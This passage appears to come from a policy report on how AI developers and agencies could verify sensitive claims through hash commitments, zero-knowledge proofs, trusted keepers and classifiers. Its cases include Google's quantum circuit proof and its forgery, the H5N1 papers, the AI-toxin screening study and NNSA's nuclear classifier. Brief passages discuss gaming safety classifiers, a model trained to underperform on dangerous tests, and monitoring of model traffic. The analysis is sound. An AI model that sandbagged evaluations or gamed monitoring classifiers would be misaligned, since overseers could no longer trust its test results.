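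A match shows that the document existed when Orrin Labs published *c* and hasn't changed since, but not that its contents are true. A company can commit to a false report as easily as to an accurate one, though it can't secretly correct the false one after the facts come out.

A hash hides a document only if outsiders can't guess what the document contains. Suppose Orrin Labs commits to the sentence "We rate Tarn's cyber capability as High". A rival can hash that sentence with "Low", "Medium" and "High" in turn and see which result matches the published hash. To prevent this, Orrin Labs can hash the document *m* together with a long random string *r*, publish *c* = H(*r*, *m*), and release *r* when it releases the document. The rival would then have to guess *r* too, which is infeasible if *r* contains 256 random bits.

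A company can also cheat by committing to several documents. It could publish one hash for a report that rates Tarn "High" and another for one that rates it "Low", then reveal whichever report turned out to be right. The remedy is a public list that keeps every hash, including those for documents the company never reveals.

Commitments could also make redacted reports easier to trust. If Orrin Labs hashed each part of its report separately, each with a different random string, it could give an agency the success rates and withhold the exploit. The agency could check that the success rates came word for word from the original. A reviewer would still have to judge whether the one-paragraph description of the prompts and tools was fair, because the hashes can't be used to check a paraphrase.

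### Anthropic's ledger of software flaws

Anthropic (2026) keeps a public ledger of commitments for flaws that its Claude models, including an early version of Claude Mythos, find in open-source software. Each entry is a hash of one finding, made with the standard function SHA-3-512. Anthropic (2026) explains the format of the hashed document on a separate page. The document includes the project's name, the type of flaw and its place in the code, the technical details, the steps to reproduce it, and a hash of the file that demonstrates it. The format fixes the order of the fields and the spacing, because a stray space would change the hash. The listed fields include no random string to make guessing harder, but an outsider would have to guess the whole technical report exactly to match the hash.

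The ledger reveals more about a finding as the people who maintain the software learn of it and get time to fix it.

| Stage | What the public can see |
|---|---|
| Before Anthropic tells the maintainer | The hash and the commitment date |
| After it sends the report | Also the status, the severity ratings and the date of discovery |
| After the disclosure window closes | Also the finding's identifier, the project and the type of flaw, normally with the full hashed document |

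On November 2, 2026, the ledger had 7,349 entries. Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws in 680 projects and knew of patches for 629 of those flaws, or about one in eight. An agency may find these totals more useful than the hashes, because they suggest that more than 4,000 reported flaws were still unpatched.

A hash can't show that a finding is real, because the hash of a mistaken finding looks like any other, so that evidence has to come from elsewhere. Outside security firms reviewed 6,376 findings and confirmed 94.2% of them, counting duplicates and real flaws that maintainers may choose not to fix. But Anthropic sent 3,225 of its 5,087 reports to maintainers without that review, and warns that these may include false positives.

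The ledger's "date committed" does not by itself prove when a finding existed. Anthropic takes that date from its own records, and it can be earlier than the day Anthropic computed or first listed the hash. An outsider who wants proof needs a dated copy of the ledger from a web archive or a similar source.

Anthropic never removes a hash, which makes it harder to reveal only convenient findings. But if it withdraws a finding before revealing it, readers see the hash, the date and the word "withdrawn", but not the reason. The reason may be innocent, since even editing a finding's details produces a new hash and a new entry. An agency could ask an outside reviewer to inspect a sample of the withdrawn findings.

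### How a zero-knowledge proof works

A commitment could let Gold Eagle check months later that Orrin Labs had not altered its report, while a zero-knowledge proof could show Gold Eagle today that the exploit works.

According to *Efficient Branch-and-Bound Testing and Verification of zkVMs* (2026), such a proof must have three properties. Completeness means that the checker accepts true statements, and soundness means that it rejects false ones except with negligible probability. Zero knowledge means that the checker learns nothing about the secret beyond the truth of the statement. The prover shows that it knows a secret *w* that satisfies a relation R(*x*, *w*), where *x* is public. For Orrin Labs, *x* would be the Ledgerpost program, *w* would be the exploit, and R would hold if running the program on the exploit gave an outsider control of the server.

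Zero-knowledge proofs work on equations, and translating a statement into equations by hand is laborious and easy to get wrong. A zero-knowledge virtual machine, or zkVM, avoids most of this work. The user writes an ordinary program, and the zkVM runs it on the secret input, records every step and produces a proof that each step followed the rules. Trail of Bits' *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* gives the example of a program that adds two secret numbers. Someone who checks the proof learns that the total was 5, but can't tell whether the numbers were 2 and 3 or 1 and 4.

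To use a zkVM, a developer has to write its claim as a public program that accepts the secret if the claim is true and rejects it otherwise.

### Google's secret circuit

Elliptic-curve cryptography protects Bitcoin, web traffic and much else. A large enough quantum computer could work out a user's private key from the public one. No such machine exists, so people planning to replace the encryption want to know how large it would have to be. Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026) estimated in *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* that fewer than 500,000 physical qubits (the basic units of a quantum computer's memory) would be enough, about a twentieth of the previous estimate. The team, mostly from Google, had designed better circuits (sequences of quantum operations).

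Google's team decided to withhold its quantum circuits because an attacker could use a detailed design, and replacing encryption takes far longer than patching a program. The team still published the size of the circuits, because people who overestimate how large the machine must be may put off replacing their encryption. It also worried about publishing a number with no support, since an unfounded estimate could damage public confidence, which a cryptocurrency's value partly depends on. *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* (Babbush and Neven, 2026) mentions that Google engaged with the US government about how to share the work, but does not specify whether officials saw the circuits.

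The proof works as follows:

1. Google wrote its secret circuit as a file. The circuit adds two points on the curve that Bitcoin uses, a calculation that an attack repeats many times. It contains only operations that an ordinary computer can simulate.
2. Google published a hash of the file, which commits it to one particular circuit.
3. It also published a checking program that simulates a circuit and counts the operations and qubits it uses.
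4. The program derives 9,024 random test inputs from the contents of the circuit file. Google could not choose easy tests, because any change to the file changes all of them.
5. The program accepts the circuit only if it gives the correct answer on every test and stays within stated limits on size and cost.
6. Google ran the program in a zkVM called SP1 and published the resulting proof, which anyone can check without seeing the circuit.

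The attack still works if the circuit is wrong on a small share of inputs, so Google only needed to show that it is right at least 99% of the time. A less accurate circuit would have at most a 0.99^9024 chance, or about 2^−130, of passing all 9,024 tests. The probability has to be this small because someone could cheat by making trivial changes to a bad circuit, getting a new set of tests each time, until it happened to pass.

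Google proved the limits for two circuits, one designed to use fewer qubits and the other fewer Toffoli gates, the operations that largely determine how long an attack takes. A logical qubit is an error-corrected unit made of many physical qubits. The last column of the table gives the figures from a forged proof that Trail of Bits later produced.

| Proven upper limit | Google, fewer qubits | Google, fewer gates | Forgery |
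|---|---|---|---|
| Logical qubits | 1,175 | 1,425 | 1,164 |
| Toffoli gates | 2,700,000 | 2,100,000 | 0 |
| Total operations | 17,000,000 | 17,000,000 | 8,300,000 |

The proof covers a single point addition. A full attack needs 28 point additions and 16 extra qubits, and the table lookups for each addition use another 196,608 gates. With the low-qubit circuit, a full attack therefore needs (2,700,000 + 196,608) × 28, or about 81 million, gates and 1,191 logical qubits. Both figures are within the published estimate of 90 million gates and 1,200 qubits, and any reader who accepts the standard design of the attack can repeat the calculation.

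The rest of the estimate depends on hardware that nobody has built. To get from logical qubits to 500,000 physical ones, Babbush and colleagues assumed a certain error rate and layout. Their most quoted figure, about nine minutes to break a key, also assumes a particular reaction time and a machine that has already done half the calculation. Other scientists can criticize these assumptions in the usual way. The proof doesn't support them, so an official would be mistaken to believe that Google had "proved" the nine-minute figure.

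The proof revealed a little about the design, including a technique called windowed arithmetic, but earlier published attacks had used the same techniques. The numbers also gave other researchers a target, and Bischoff reports in *Why mathematicians are suddenly hiding research results* that the algorithm stayed secret for only a few days.

### The forged proof

In April 2026, about two weeks after Google's announcement, the security firm Trail of Bits published a false proof that it had a circuit better than both of Google's on every measure. The proof passed Google's own verification and was cryptographically indistinguishable from a proof of a real advance. The circuit supposedly used no Toffoli gates, but a quantum circuit can't do this calculation without them.

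Trail of Bits had exploited bugs in the checking program. The program accepted malformed operations, which ran without adding to the gate count. It also allowed operations that erase information, which a quantum circuit of this kind can't perform. The forged circuit actually used almost six million Toffoli gates, more than twice as many as either of Google's circuits. The zkVM correctly proved that the program had accepted the forged circuit, but the program should have rejected it.

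Google fixed the bugs, and Trail of Bits agreed that the scientific claims still held. Until then, the published proof had shown only that Google had either a good circuit or a forged proof. Anyone who believed the result during those two weeks was relying on Google's reputation, although the proof was meant to make that unnecessary.

Google's programmers had switched off some safety checks, probably because a proof takes much more computation to produce when it includes a check that runs millions of times. Developers who try to prove other complicated findings will be tempted to do the same.

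Errors can also occur in the software beneath the checking program. *SoK* (2026), a survey of security tools for these proofs, treats each stage of a zkVM as something users must trust separately. *Proving the Wrong Program* (2026) explains that if the compiler, which translates the program for the machine, makes a mistake, the zkVM can produce a valid proof of a calculation the programmer never wrote. It also cites a forged withdrawal in September 2026 that cost the payment protocol Payy about $1.9 million. Payy's own code was correct, but the proof system it relied on had a bug. *Revealing Semantic Gaps in Zero-Knowledge Virtual Machines via Obligation-Targeted Semantic Fuzzing* (2026) reports 14 previously unknown flaws in zkVMs that secure billions of dollars. The maintainers have patched all 14.

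Trail of Bits concluded that zero-knowledge proofs redistribute trust instead of eliminating it. People who would have trusted scientific experts now trust compilers, proof systems and cryptographers. An agency may well prefer this, since software is easier to examine than Orrin Labs' motives. But it should pay someone to attack the checking program before relying on a proof. It should also publish the program if it can, because Trail of Bits could find the bugs only because Google had released the code and instructions.

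### Which findings a program can check

Google's claim was unusually well suited to being proved without revealing the method, because the secret was a file, the tests were arithmetic, and a computer could check each answer.

An exploit is also a file, and a computer can often check whether it works. *Cheesecloth* (Cuéllar, Harris and colleagues, 2023) describes a system for proving that a program has a flaw without revealing the flaw or the input that exploits it. The system is meant to help researchers when a software maker might ignore a private report and publishing the details would endanger users. The team produced proofs for Heartbleed, a flaw that leaked information from the encryption software OpenSSL, and for a memory flaw in the video software FFmpeg, which shows that the method can handle real software. However, both flaws were already well known and affected old versions, so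 the work doesn't show how a software maker or an agency would respond to a proof of a new flaw.

Blockchain programs are an easier case. *Constraint-Level Design of zkEVMs* (2025) describes how a researcher could prove that a secret series of transactions would drain a program's funds, while revealing only the state of the accounts before and after. Every computer on a blockchain follows identical rules, so an exploit that passes the check would also work on the real network. A hospital's server is less predictable because an attack's success can depend on settings, timing and how the machine arranges its memory. The proof would hold only for the server that the checking program simulated.

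A proof for Ledgerpost would have other limits. The checker would normally have to know the program and version, and an attacker could use that information to work out where to look. The maker would still need the exploit. Trail of Bits makes a similar point about defenders, who rely on technical details that a zero-knowledge proof does not provide.

A proof that the exploit works would also not show that Tarn wrote it, because Orrin Labs could have hired a human expert. The proof might satisfy Gold Eagle, which wants to know whether the flaw is real, but the analyst would learn almost nothing about what Tarn can do. To convince the analyst, Orrin Labs would have to prove that Tarn produced the exploit during the test and that nobody had put it in the prompt.

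Bypasses of a model's safeguards are harder to check. A program could run a secret prompt through the model and use a classifier to label the answer as harmful or harmless. But classifiers make mistakes, and someone trying to exaggerate a danger could search for a harmless answer that the classifier labels as harmful. The forger of a quantum circuit similarly looked for an input that the checking program would get wrong.

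No program can check whether a model helps a novice make a weapon. The result of an uplift study depends on how the researchers recruited participants, whether the participants followed the rules, and how experts graded their work. The researchers could commit to their plan before the study and to the raw data afterwards, so that they couldn't change either one unnoticed. An agency would still have to trust the people who ran the study or send its own observers.

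When a result is reassuring, a program can confirm that Tarn failed ten particular attempts, but it can't show that the search was thorough. A developer could still usefully prove how many attempts it made and how much computing each one used.

### Proving a test score

A benchmark score is the most promising AI claim to prove this way. The developer commits to the model by publishing a hash of its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. The developer then runs the model on the test and proves that the committed weights produced the answers and the score, without showing the weights to outsiders.

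Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes FlashProve, a system of this kind that lets a company prove that a given reply came from the model it had committed to. The researchers, from Anthropic and several other institutions, mention customers who want to know that nobody has secretly substituted a cheaper model. They also suggest that such proofs could help verify compliance with rules on the pace of AI development.

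An agency could use such a proof to confirm that Orrin Labs tested the same version of Tarn that it later released. It could also require the company to commit to the weights before seeing the test questions, so that it could not train Tarn on those questions. But the proof would not show whether the company had trained Tarn to do badly on dangerous tasks.

The developer has to do most of the work. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) presents a method designed for models as large as DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters. The proof stays the same size and takes an agency the same time to check, however large the model is. But to produce it, the developer has to split the model's calculations into small pieces, prove each piece and merge the results.

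That work grows with the length of the test. At a hypothetical one second per token, one machine would need more than three years to prove one of UK AISI's 100-million-token attempts with Claude Mythos Preview. Many machines could share the work, but someone would have to pay for them. The proof would also have to cover what happened on the practice network, since the model reacts to what it finds there. Cryptographic proofs therefore suit tests with short questions and answers better than simulated break-ins.

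Techniques that let someone use a model without revealing the prompt are typically faster than zero-knowledge proofs. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) builds on these techniques, adding a check that needs only a few extra tokens. Buyers should still examine cost claims in this field carefully. noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference* recalculated one published comparison from its underlying figures and found a ratio of 75, not the stated 1,000.

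Secure hardware avoids most of the extra computation because the computer runs the model normally instead of proving each step mathematically. A protected part of the computer runs the test in isolation, and the hardware signs a statement, called an attestation, that identifies the software it loaded. According to noze, companies already use attestation in commercial services. In Google's Private AI Compute, for example, a machine receives the credentials it needs only after its attestation matches the expected values.

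Two parties that don't trust each other could use such hardware to run a test together. The NSA could supply classified questions, Orrin Labs could supply Tarn's weights, and the hardware would release only the score. Executive Order 14409 calls for a classified benchmark, and this arrangement would let the agency use one without showing the company the questions or taking possession of the model. Both sides would have to trust the manufacturer and whoever guards the building. A developer might reasonably doubt that a chip in the NSA's own data centre could keep the weights from the agency, so a neutral site would be easier to accept.

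### An announcement without a proof

On December 5, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI about a finding that seems suited to these tools. While testing unreleased models, researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it about what to disclose. They said the findings were no "immediate threat to the public". They withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery, and the statement includes neither a hash nor a proof.

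Neither the companies nor the government identified the affected standards or explained whether the weaknesses reduce their security or break them completely. Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* that, without these details, people online speculated, and some feared that banks and large parts of the internet were days or weeks from being vulnerable.

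Publishing a hash would have taken almost no effort and would have let the public check later that the companies had not rewritten their findings, but it would not have calmed anyone. If either company could fully break a standard, it could demonstrate this without a zero-knowledge proof by decrypting a random message that an independent cryptographer had encrypted with a fresh key. If the attack still needs too many computing resources to run, a proof like Google's could establish an upper limit on the resources needed, although the company would probably have to name the standard.

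Neither demonstration would support the companies' reassurance that the threat is not immediate. Google's method can prove that an attack needs at most a certain amount of resources, but it can't rule out an attack that needs fewer. The public therefore has to rely on the judgment of the companies and the government.

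## Leaving the sensitive details with a trusted keeper

A developer can deposit a method with a third-party keeper, which shows it only to readers it has vetted, while everyone else gets the conclusion. Under tiered access, the keeper also sorts the material by hazard and vets people more strictly for the more hazardous parts. A keeper differs from an outside reviewer of a risk report in that it lets some people read the original themselves instead of giving them its own assessment.

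There have been two serious attempts in biology to leave sensitive details with a trusted keeper. The US government failed to set up such a system for bird flu research in 2012, but a team led by Microsoft succeeded in 2025 with a study of AI-designed toxins.

### What a keeper has to decide

Suppose Orrin Labs deposits its files on Tarn. The keeper first needs rules about who may read them. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) proposes sorting tools by risk, setting criteria for who counts as a legitimate user, and verifying that applicants meet them. A virologist at a well-known university may be a legitimate reader, but the keeper still has to confirm that she is the person writing from her address.

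The keeper also has to decide who gets which files. Logs with the commands removed could go to many researchers, the prompts and tools to a few, and the exploit perhaps only to the maker of Ledgerpost.

Someone has to pay the keeper, possibly for decades. If Orrin Labs paid every year, it could threaten to stop when the keeper gave a critic access. The keeper also needs a rule for when to release the material. An exploit can be released once the flaw is patched, but no similar event sets a release date for a correct answer about a pathogen.

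NTI points out that managed access also provides a foundation for overseeing how people use a tool. This oversight works best when the tool stays on the keeper's computers, where the keeper can log each request. Once a reader has downloaded a document, the keeper can rely only on the reader's promise to use it responsibly.

### The bird flu papers of 2011 and 2012

By 2011 the H5N1 bird flu virus had killed more than half of the several hundred people known to have caught it, but it rarely passed from one person to another. That autumn, two teams funded by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) were waiting to publish papers on altered forms of the virus that could spread between ferrets, which scientists use as stand-ins for people. Ron Fouchier's team at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam had submitted its paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team at the University of Wisconsin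 had submitted to *Nature*.

In December the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the US government, recommended redacting both papers. It wanted the journals to print the general conclusions without the methods, and the government to pass the methods to people who needed them, such as the laboratories that watch for dangerous new strains. The board worried about bioterrorism. Butler and Ledford (2012) reported that it also feared that publishing the details would lead more laboratories to work on the viruses, making an accidental release more likely. According to CIDRAP News' *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies*, the advice was not binding, but NIH agreed with it and both journals held the papers back.

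The plan depended on a keeper that did not exist, and officials had about three months to create one while two finished papers were on hold. Many of the laboratories with the strongest claim to the details were in countries where the virus was circulating, such as Indonesia, Vietnam and Egypt. Flu research relied on samples from those countries, and they could have become less willing to supply them if Washington chose who was allowed to read the details. In February 2012, experts convened by the World Health Organization (WHO) discussed who would hold the details and on what terms. They saw no way to set up such a system quickly, and WHO advised publishing both papers in full.

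The law made selective sharing even harder. Since 1985, US policy has been to use classification when federally funded basic research must be restricted for security reasons. Classification would have shut out most foreign laboratories. If a federal office held the methods unclassified, someone could request them under the Freedom of Information Act. US export rules exempt research that scientists intend to publish, but a method they deliberately withheld could lose that exemption. Each foreign reader might then need a licence.

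The Dutch government treated publication as an export and required Fouchier to obtain a licence before sending his revised paper to *Science*. He applied under protest and received it in late April. A Dutch court upheld the requirement in 2013, and an appeal court set that ruling aside in 2015 without deciding whether he had needed the licence.

The board met again on March 29 and 30, 2012, to consider the revised papers. It unanimously recommended publishing Kawaoka's in full. It voted 12 to 6 to recommend publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's after further review and revision, according to NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012). Because there was no way to share the methods selectively, the board was in practice choosing between full publication and none.

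The board also changed course because it had come to think that the revised papers would not immediately enable anyone to cause harm. In Scientific American's *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies*, Kawaoka said that members now better understood what the work meant for public health, because his team had been able to explain how close circulating viruses were to one that could spread between mammals. Laboratories needed to know what the warning signs were in order to watch for them.

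The US health secretary accepted the advice on April 20, and the papers appeared in May and June with their methods included. The board still asked the government to develop a system of controlled access for sensitive research. The episode is good evidence that a keeper is very hard to set up in an emergency, but weaker evidence of how well one would work if it already existed.

### The toxin study of 2025

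Companies that make custom DNA use software to compare each order with the sequences of known toxins and pathogens. In late 2023 Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and his colleague Bruce Wittmann found that freely available AI tools could redesign the toxin ricin so that this software often failed to recognize it. Wittmann and colleagues published the full study in *Science* in October 2025.

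The researchers tested 72 proteins, of which 62 were toxins chosen because they were subject to export controls or caused other concern, and 10 came from viruses. AI tools generated between a few hundred and a couple of thousand variants of each, or roughly 76,000 in total according to Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards*. The researchers made none of the variants in a laboratory, but used computer predictions to estimate which were likely to work like the originals. The study therefore showed a gap in the screening, but did not show that anyone could get a working toxin through it.

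Before the fix, the software flagged nearly all the original proteins, but results for the variants differed widely between tools. Some tools flagged hardly any of the variants most likely to work, and in some cases detection of ricin variants fell to zero, according to eWeek's *‘Up to 100%’ of AI-Crafted Toxins Escape DNA Screens*. Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues reported in *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders* that after the fix, the tools detected an average of 97% of the variants most likely to work. That average excludes the less plausible variants, so multiplying the missing 3% by 76,000 would not give a count of dangerous designs.

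Horvitz and Wittmann first told the people who could repair the software. They took the ricin variants to the leaders of two large DNA manufacturers, Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies, and asked them to test their screening. They also shared the result with a few trusted contacts, some of them in government, and with biosecurity officials at the White House science office. Jacob Beal, whose employer makes screening software, asked whom else the team could safely tell. According to Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project*, the team reasoned that anyone with the tools and skill to repeat the experiment within hours was close enough to the problem to be included. Beal said there was no point in trying to shut such people out.

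In July 2024 the team disclosed the vulnerability and its fix to the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group that now has more than 40 members in 10 countries. The work became public in a preprint that December.

In a Microsoft podcast, Wittmann recalled that the major screening platforms had patched the original flaw within a week or two, but that the team then spent between a year and a half and nearly two years deciding which details to include in the paper. Some of the experts it consulted thought such details should never be shared, while others thought nobody could build defences without them. The team submitted a version that withheld some details, and the reviewers at *Science* asked for them.

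### How IBBIS keeps the files

The solution was to deposit the sensitive material with the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit based in Geneva. Its technical lead, Tessa Alexanian, described three tiers in the podcast.

| Material | How it might help someone who wanted to do harm |
|---|---|
| The redesigned protein sequences | Saves the work of setting up the AI tools |
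| The sequences, with a record of which ones the software flagged | Also shows which designs got through |
| The code | Makes the whole process ready to run |

The authors decided what belonged in the tiers by asking how much easier each item would make an attack for someone who already had the public tools. This is a better test than whether an item sounds alarming, and it allowed them to publish more. The *Science* paper contains much information that the preprint left out, and Alexanian said that biologists found it more convincing than earlier warnings that offered little data.

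Applicants give their identity, affiliation and intended use of the material. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request, and successful applicants sign an agreement with nondisclosure terms, according to Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*. The default is to grant access. IBBIS tells rejected applicants why it refused them and invites them to reply if they think it is wrong. This is similar to the right of appeal that US agencies have over a tearline.

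Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to run the programme permanently, so IBBIS doesn't have to ask the company for money each year. The plan provides for releasing material when the risks subside, and for another trusted organization to take over if IBBIS can't continue. This condition for release is vaguer than the fixed deadlines for disclosing software flaws, though it is hard to see what date anyone could have chosen.

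IBBIS is not entirely independent of the research it guards, because Alexanian co-wrote the paper. This is harmless while the readers are defenders who want to improve their software. It would matter more if a critic wanted the files to show that the study had exaggerated the danger, because IBBIS would then be deciding whether to give access to someone who hoped to discredit its own staff's work. Giving reasons for refusals helps here too.

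The same team has since used the arrangement again for *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026), publishing their conclusions and leaving the hazardous data with IBBIS. They gave four repaired tools a harder test. Two handled it without further changes, and upgraded versions of the other two did better than the originals. The team also warned that better design tools could make the present kind of screening ineffective, so readers will gradually learn less about the current danger from a keeper's files on today's software.

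A standing consortium, the SBRC, now handles new reports of such flaws. Alexanian, Beal and Lababidi describe it in *Coordinating Vulnerability Disclosure for Biosecurity Sequence Screening Tools* and note that a flaw in one screening tool tends to appear in others. Whoever finds one therefore has to warn many software makers at about the same time, which is much easier if the makers already belong to the same group.

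### When the government holds the secret

Anthropic wanted to know whether its models would help someone build a nuclear weapon. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the US Department of Energy, knows how these weapons work but can't tell AI companies, so Anthropic needed a conclusion it could use without those details.

The NNSA began testing Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024 and later tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet. According to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info*, Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment. Anthropic did not disclose the findings.

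After a year of testing, NNSA and Anthropic began building a classifier to distinguish worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. NNSA wrote a list of warning signs at a classification level that let it share the list with Anthropic, whose staff turned it into the classifier. They then used example prompts from NNSA to generate test prompts (more than 300, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*). NNSA checked the classifier's labels, and Anthropic made changes and repeated the process. Because the prompts were artificial, Anthropic didn't have to show the government its customers' conversations.

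The classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones, and 96.2% of all its labels were right. About 73% of the prompts must have been harmful, since the misses made up 5.2% of the harmful prompts and 3.8% of the total. If there were exactly 300 prompts, about 219 were harmful, of which the classifier missed 11, and about 81 were harmless. The perfect score on harmless prompts is weaker evidence than it looks, because a classifier that wrongly flags 3.6% of harmless conversations would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of 81.

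Most real conversations about nuclear subjects are harmless, so even a classifier with a small error rate can raise more false alarms than real ones. Suppose that 100 of every 10,000 such conversations are dangerous and that the classifier wrongly flags 2% of the rest. It would catch about 95 dangerous conversations and flag 198 harmless ones, so about two-thirds of the alarms would be false. Anthropic did find false alarms after it began running the classifier on a share of Claude's traffic. During a period of tension in the Middle East, the classifier flagged people who were only discussing the news. A further review of several flagged conversations together showed that these were harmless. The classifier also caught Anthropic's own testers, who did not know it was running.

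Anthropic could not check the list of warning signs itself. The test prompts came from the same source, so if NNSA had left out a dangerous topic, either by oversight or because naming it would reveal a secret, the test would probably have left it out too. The classifier could score 94.8% and still miss that topic entirely. Staff without access to the classified material also couldn't tell whether the 11 or so missed prompts were trivial or the most dangerous in the set. NNSA could judge both points, and Anthropic had to trust its judgment. NNSA had to rely on Anthropic's account of how the classifier performed on real users.

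This mutual trust was reasonable because both sides wanted the filter to work and neither had an obvious use for what the other withheld; NNSA, for example, could learn little about nuclear weapons from a chatbot.

### Between an AI developer and a security agency

The 2025 arrangement had an organization willing to hold the files and money to pay for it, both of which the 2012 plan lacked. Because a private company led the work and a private body held the results, the arrangement avoided some of the difficulties of federal records, though export law can still apply to what IBBIS sends abroad. *Science* also agreed to publish a paper with part of its evidence stored elsewhere.

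The most important difference was probably that the toxin team had a fix to distribute. Screening companies installed it before the public heard of the problem, so nobody was left exposed while the team argued about tiers for more than a year. In 2012, every month of delay kept flu laboratories from information they might have needed. The toxin material was also less dangerous, since anyone could get the tools and nobody had shown that the designs worked. The 2025 success is therefore weak evidence that a keeper could have handled the flu papers.

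A trusted keeper is a good choice for elicitation techniques and biological test questions, because outside researchers have good reasons to study them and there is time to vet those researchers. The Ledgerpost exploit is a poor fit because many hospitals would have installed the patch by the time a committee had vetted anyone beyond the program's maker.

A keeper could give a security agency information that a risk rating leaves out. If Orrin Labs deposited Tarn's prompts and tools, an NSA analyst could read them at the keeper's office, judge whether a criminal could repeat the three weeks of preparation, and take away notes on how hard it would be, but no copies. Orrin Labs would not have to send a file that the agency could run, or could lose in a breach like the SharePoint attacks, whose victims included NNSA.

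The arrangement would be much weaker against an agency that wanted the method for its own operations. A university researcher who breaks a nondisclosure agreement risks being sued and losing their career. If an intelligence agency broke one, the keeper would probably never find out, because the resulting operation would be secret. An analyst applying for access might not be allowed to state the intended use truthfully. A court could also order a keeper in the United States to hand over its files. A keeper in Geneva would be harder to compel, but the NSA's job includes collecting information from organizations abroad.

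Another part of government could act as keeper, as NNSA did, and CAISI is the obvious candidate. But NNSA was easy to trust with Claude's nuclear answers because it did not need them. The NSA has a use for new exploits, and specialists from national-security agencies already take part in CAISI's work. Orrin Labs would need to know which specialists could open the files and have a record of every time they did.

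## How much a conclusion gives away

Redactions, proofs and trusted keepers all depend on a method staying secret after people learn the conclusion. But outsiders who learn the conclusion know there is a method to find, and they may work it out from the conclusion and other public knowledge. This is called reconstruction. Withholding the method protects defenders if reconstruction takes longer than the fix.

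Suppose hospitals need 30 days to patch Ledgerpost after Orrin Labs announces its finding. If an outsider needs 60 days to rebuild the exploit, the hospitals will finish patching before the attack exists. If the outsider needs only ten, the hospitals are exposed for 20 days, compared with 30 if Orrin Labs had published the exploit at once. In general, if rebuilding the exploit takes *R* days and patching takes *F* days, the exposure lasts *F* − *R* days, or zero if *R* is larger. Withholding the exploit therefore shortens the exposure even if an outsider rebuilds it before patching is finished.

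The announcement may lead attackers to rebuild the method sooner, but it may also lead hospitals to act sooner. Without it, attackers would remain unaware, but the hospitals would have no reason to act.

### Google's two-month secret

Google's quantum circuits offer close to a natural experiment in how much a conclusion gives away. On March 31, 2026, Google published its estimate for breaking elliptic-curve cryptography, along with the zero-knowledge proof, but kept the circuits secret. On June 1, a French cryptographer published circuits that need similar computing resources. *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* (Schrottenloher, 2026) explains them in full. The secret lasted two months, not the few days Bischoff reported.

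| Circuit for one point addition | Google | Schrottenloher |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer qubits: logical qubits | 1,175 | 1,192 |
| Fewer qubits: Toffoli gates | 2.7 million | 2.4 million |
| Fewer gates: logical qubits | 1,425 | 1,446 |
| Fewer gates: Toffoli gates | 2.1 million | 1.9 million |

Schrottenloher's circuits need about 1.5% more qubits and roughly 10% fewer gates than Google's. The circuits differ in detail, but an attacker would care only about how many qubits and gates they need.

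On the day the preprint appeared, Craig Gidney, who found Google's improvement, explained in *The French have the Quantum Circuits* (2026) why the secret had been weak. He wrote that the team had already published the key idea four months before the announcement, in a paper on a different quantum algorithm. Both algorithms depend on multiplication, and the paper showed how to multiply using fewer qubits, so anyone who read it could apply the method to the other algorithm. The team had not expected the secret to last the year.

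Adding two points on the curve involves dividing one 256-bit number by another in modular arithmetic. The usual tool, the extended Euclidean algorithm, works on two pairs of numbers at once. One pair shrinks to a known result while the other builds up the answer. A quantum computer can't simply erase intermediate values, so it needs many qubits to hold everything. The improved method is fairly simple. It runs the algorithm on the shrinking pair alone and records each step, then replays the record on the other pair once the qubits that held the shrinking pair are free. Schrottenloher calculates that the record takes about 2.12 qubits per bit of the number and that the replay adds two full-length numbers, for a minimum of about 4.12 qubits per bit plus some overhead.

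Google's announcement also helped. Babbush and colleagues had published a figure of roughly 4.5 qubits per bit, from which a specialist can work out how much the circuit can store at any moment and so rule out many designs. Their paper also made clear that they had used the standard form of the attack, not a compressed form that uses fewer qubits but far more gates. The announcement therefore supplied a target and showed which part of the attack to improve, while the earlier paper supplied the method. A secret that didn't build on published work might have lasted longer.

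Once one person had published the method, others improved on it quickly. *ECDSA.Fail* (Long, Pender and colleagues, 2026) describes a public contest, launched on May 30, in which people and their AI agents competed to reduce the qubits and gates such a circuit needs. Entries used the record-and-replay design only after Schrottenloher had published it. This is weak evidence about whether AI agents could have found the idea alone, because the contest was only days old at the time and had few participants. By July 26, the contestants had cut the product of qubits and gates to half of Google's best figure. Part of that gain came from an easier version of the task, but a variant that fits the usual form of the attack still used fewer qubits and fewer gates than either of Google's circuits, though the groups count some resources differently. Justin Drake of the Ethereum Foundation co-wrote both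 *ECDSA.Fail* and the paper in which Google withheld its circuits.

### Gidney's case against announcing a secret

Gidney expects secrets of this kind to fail even when no earlier paper gives them away.

Saying that you have a solution but won't share it attracts attention. Quantum computing is a tiny field, and Gidney thinks wide publicity could multiply the number of people working on one of its problems a hundredfold. The figure is a guess, but Gidney could point to a public contest being set up as a direct result of Google's paper.

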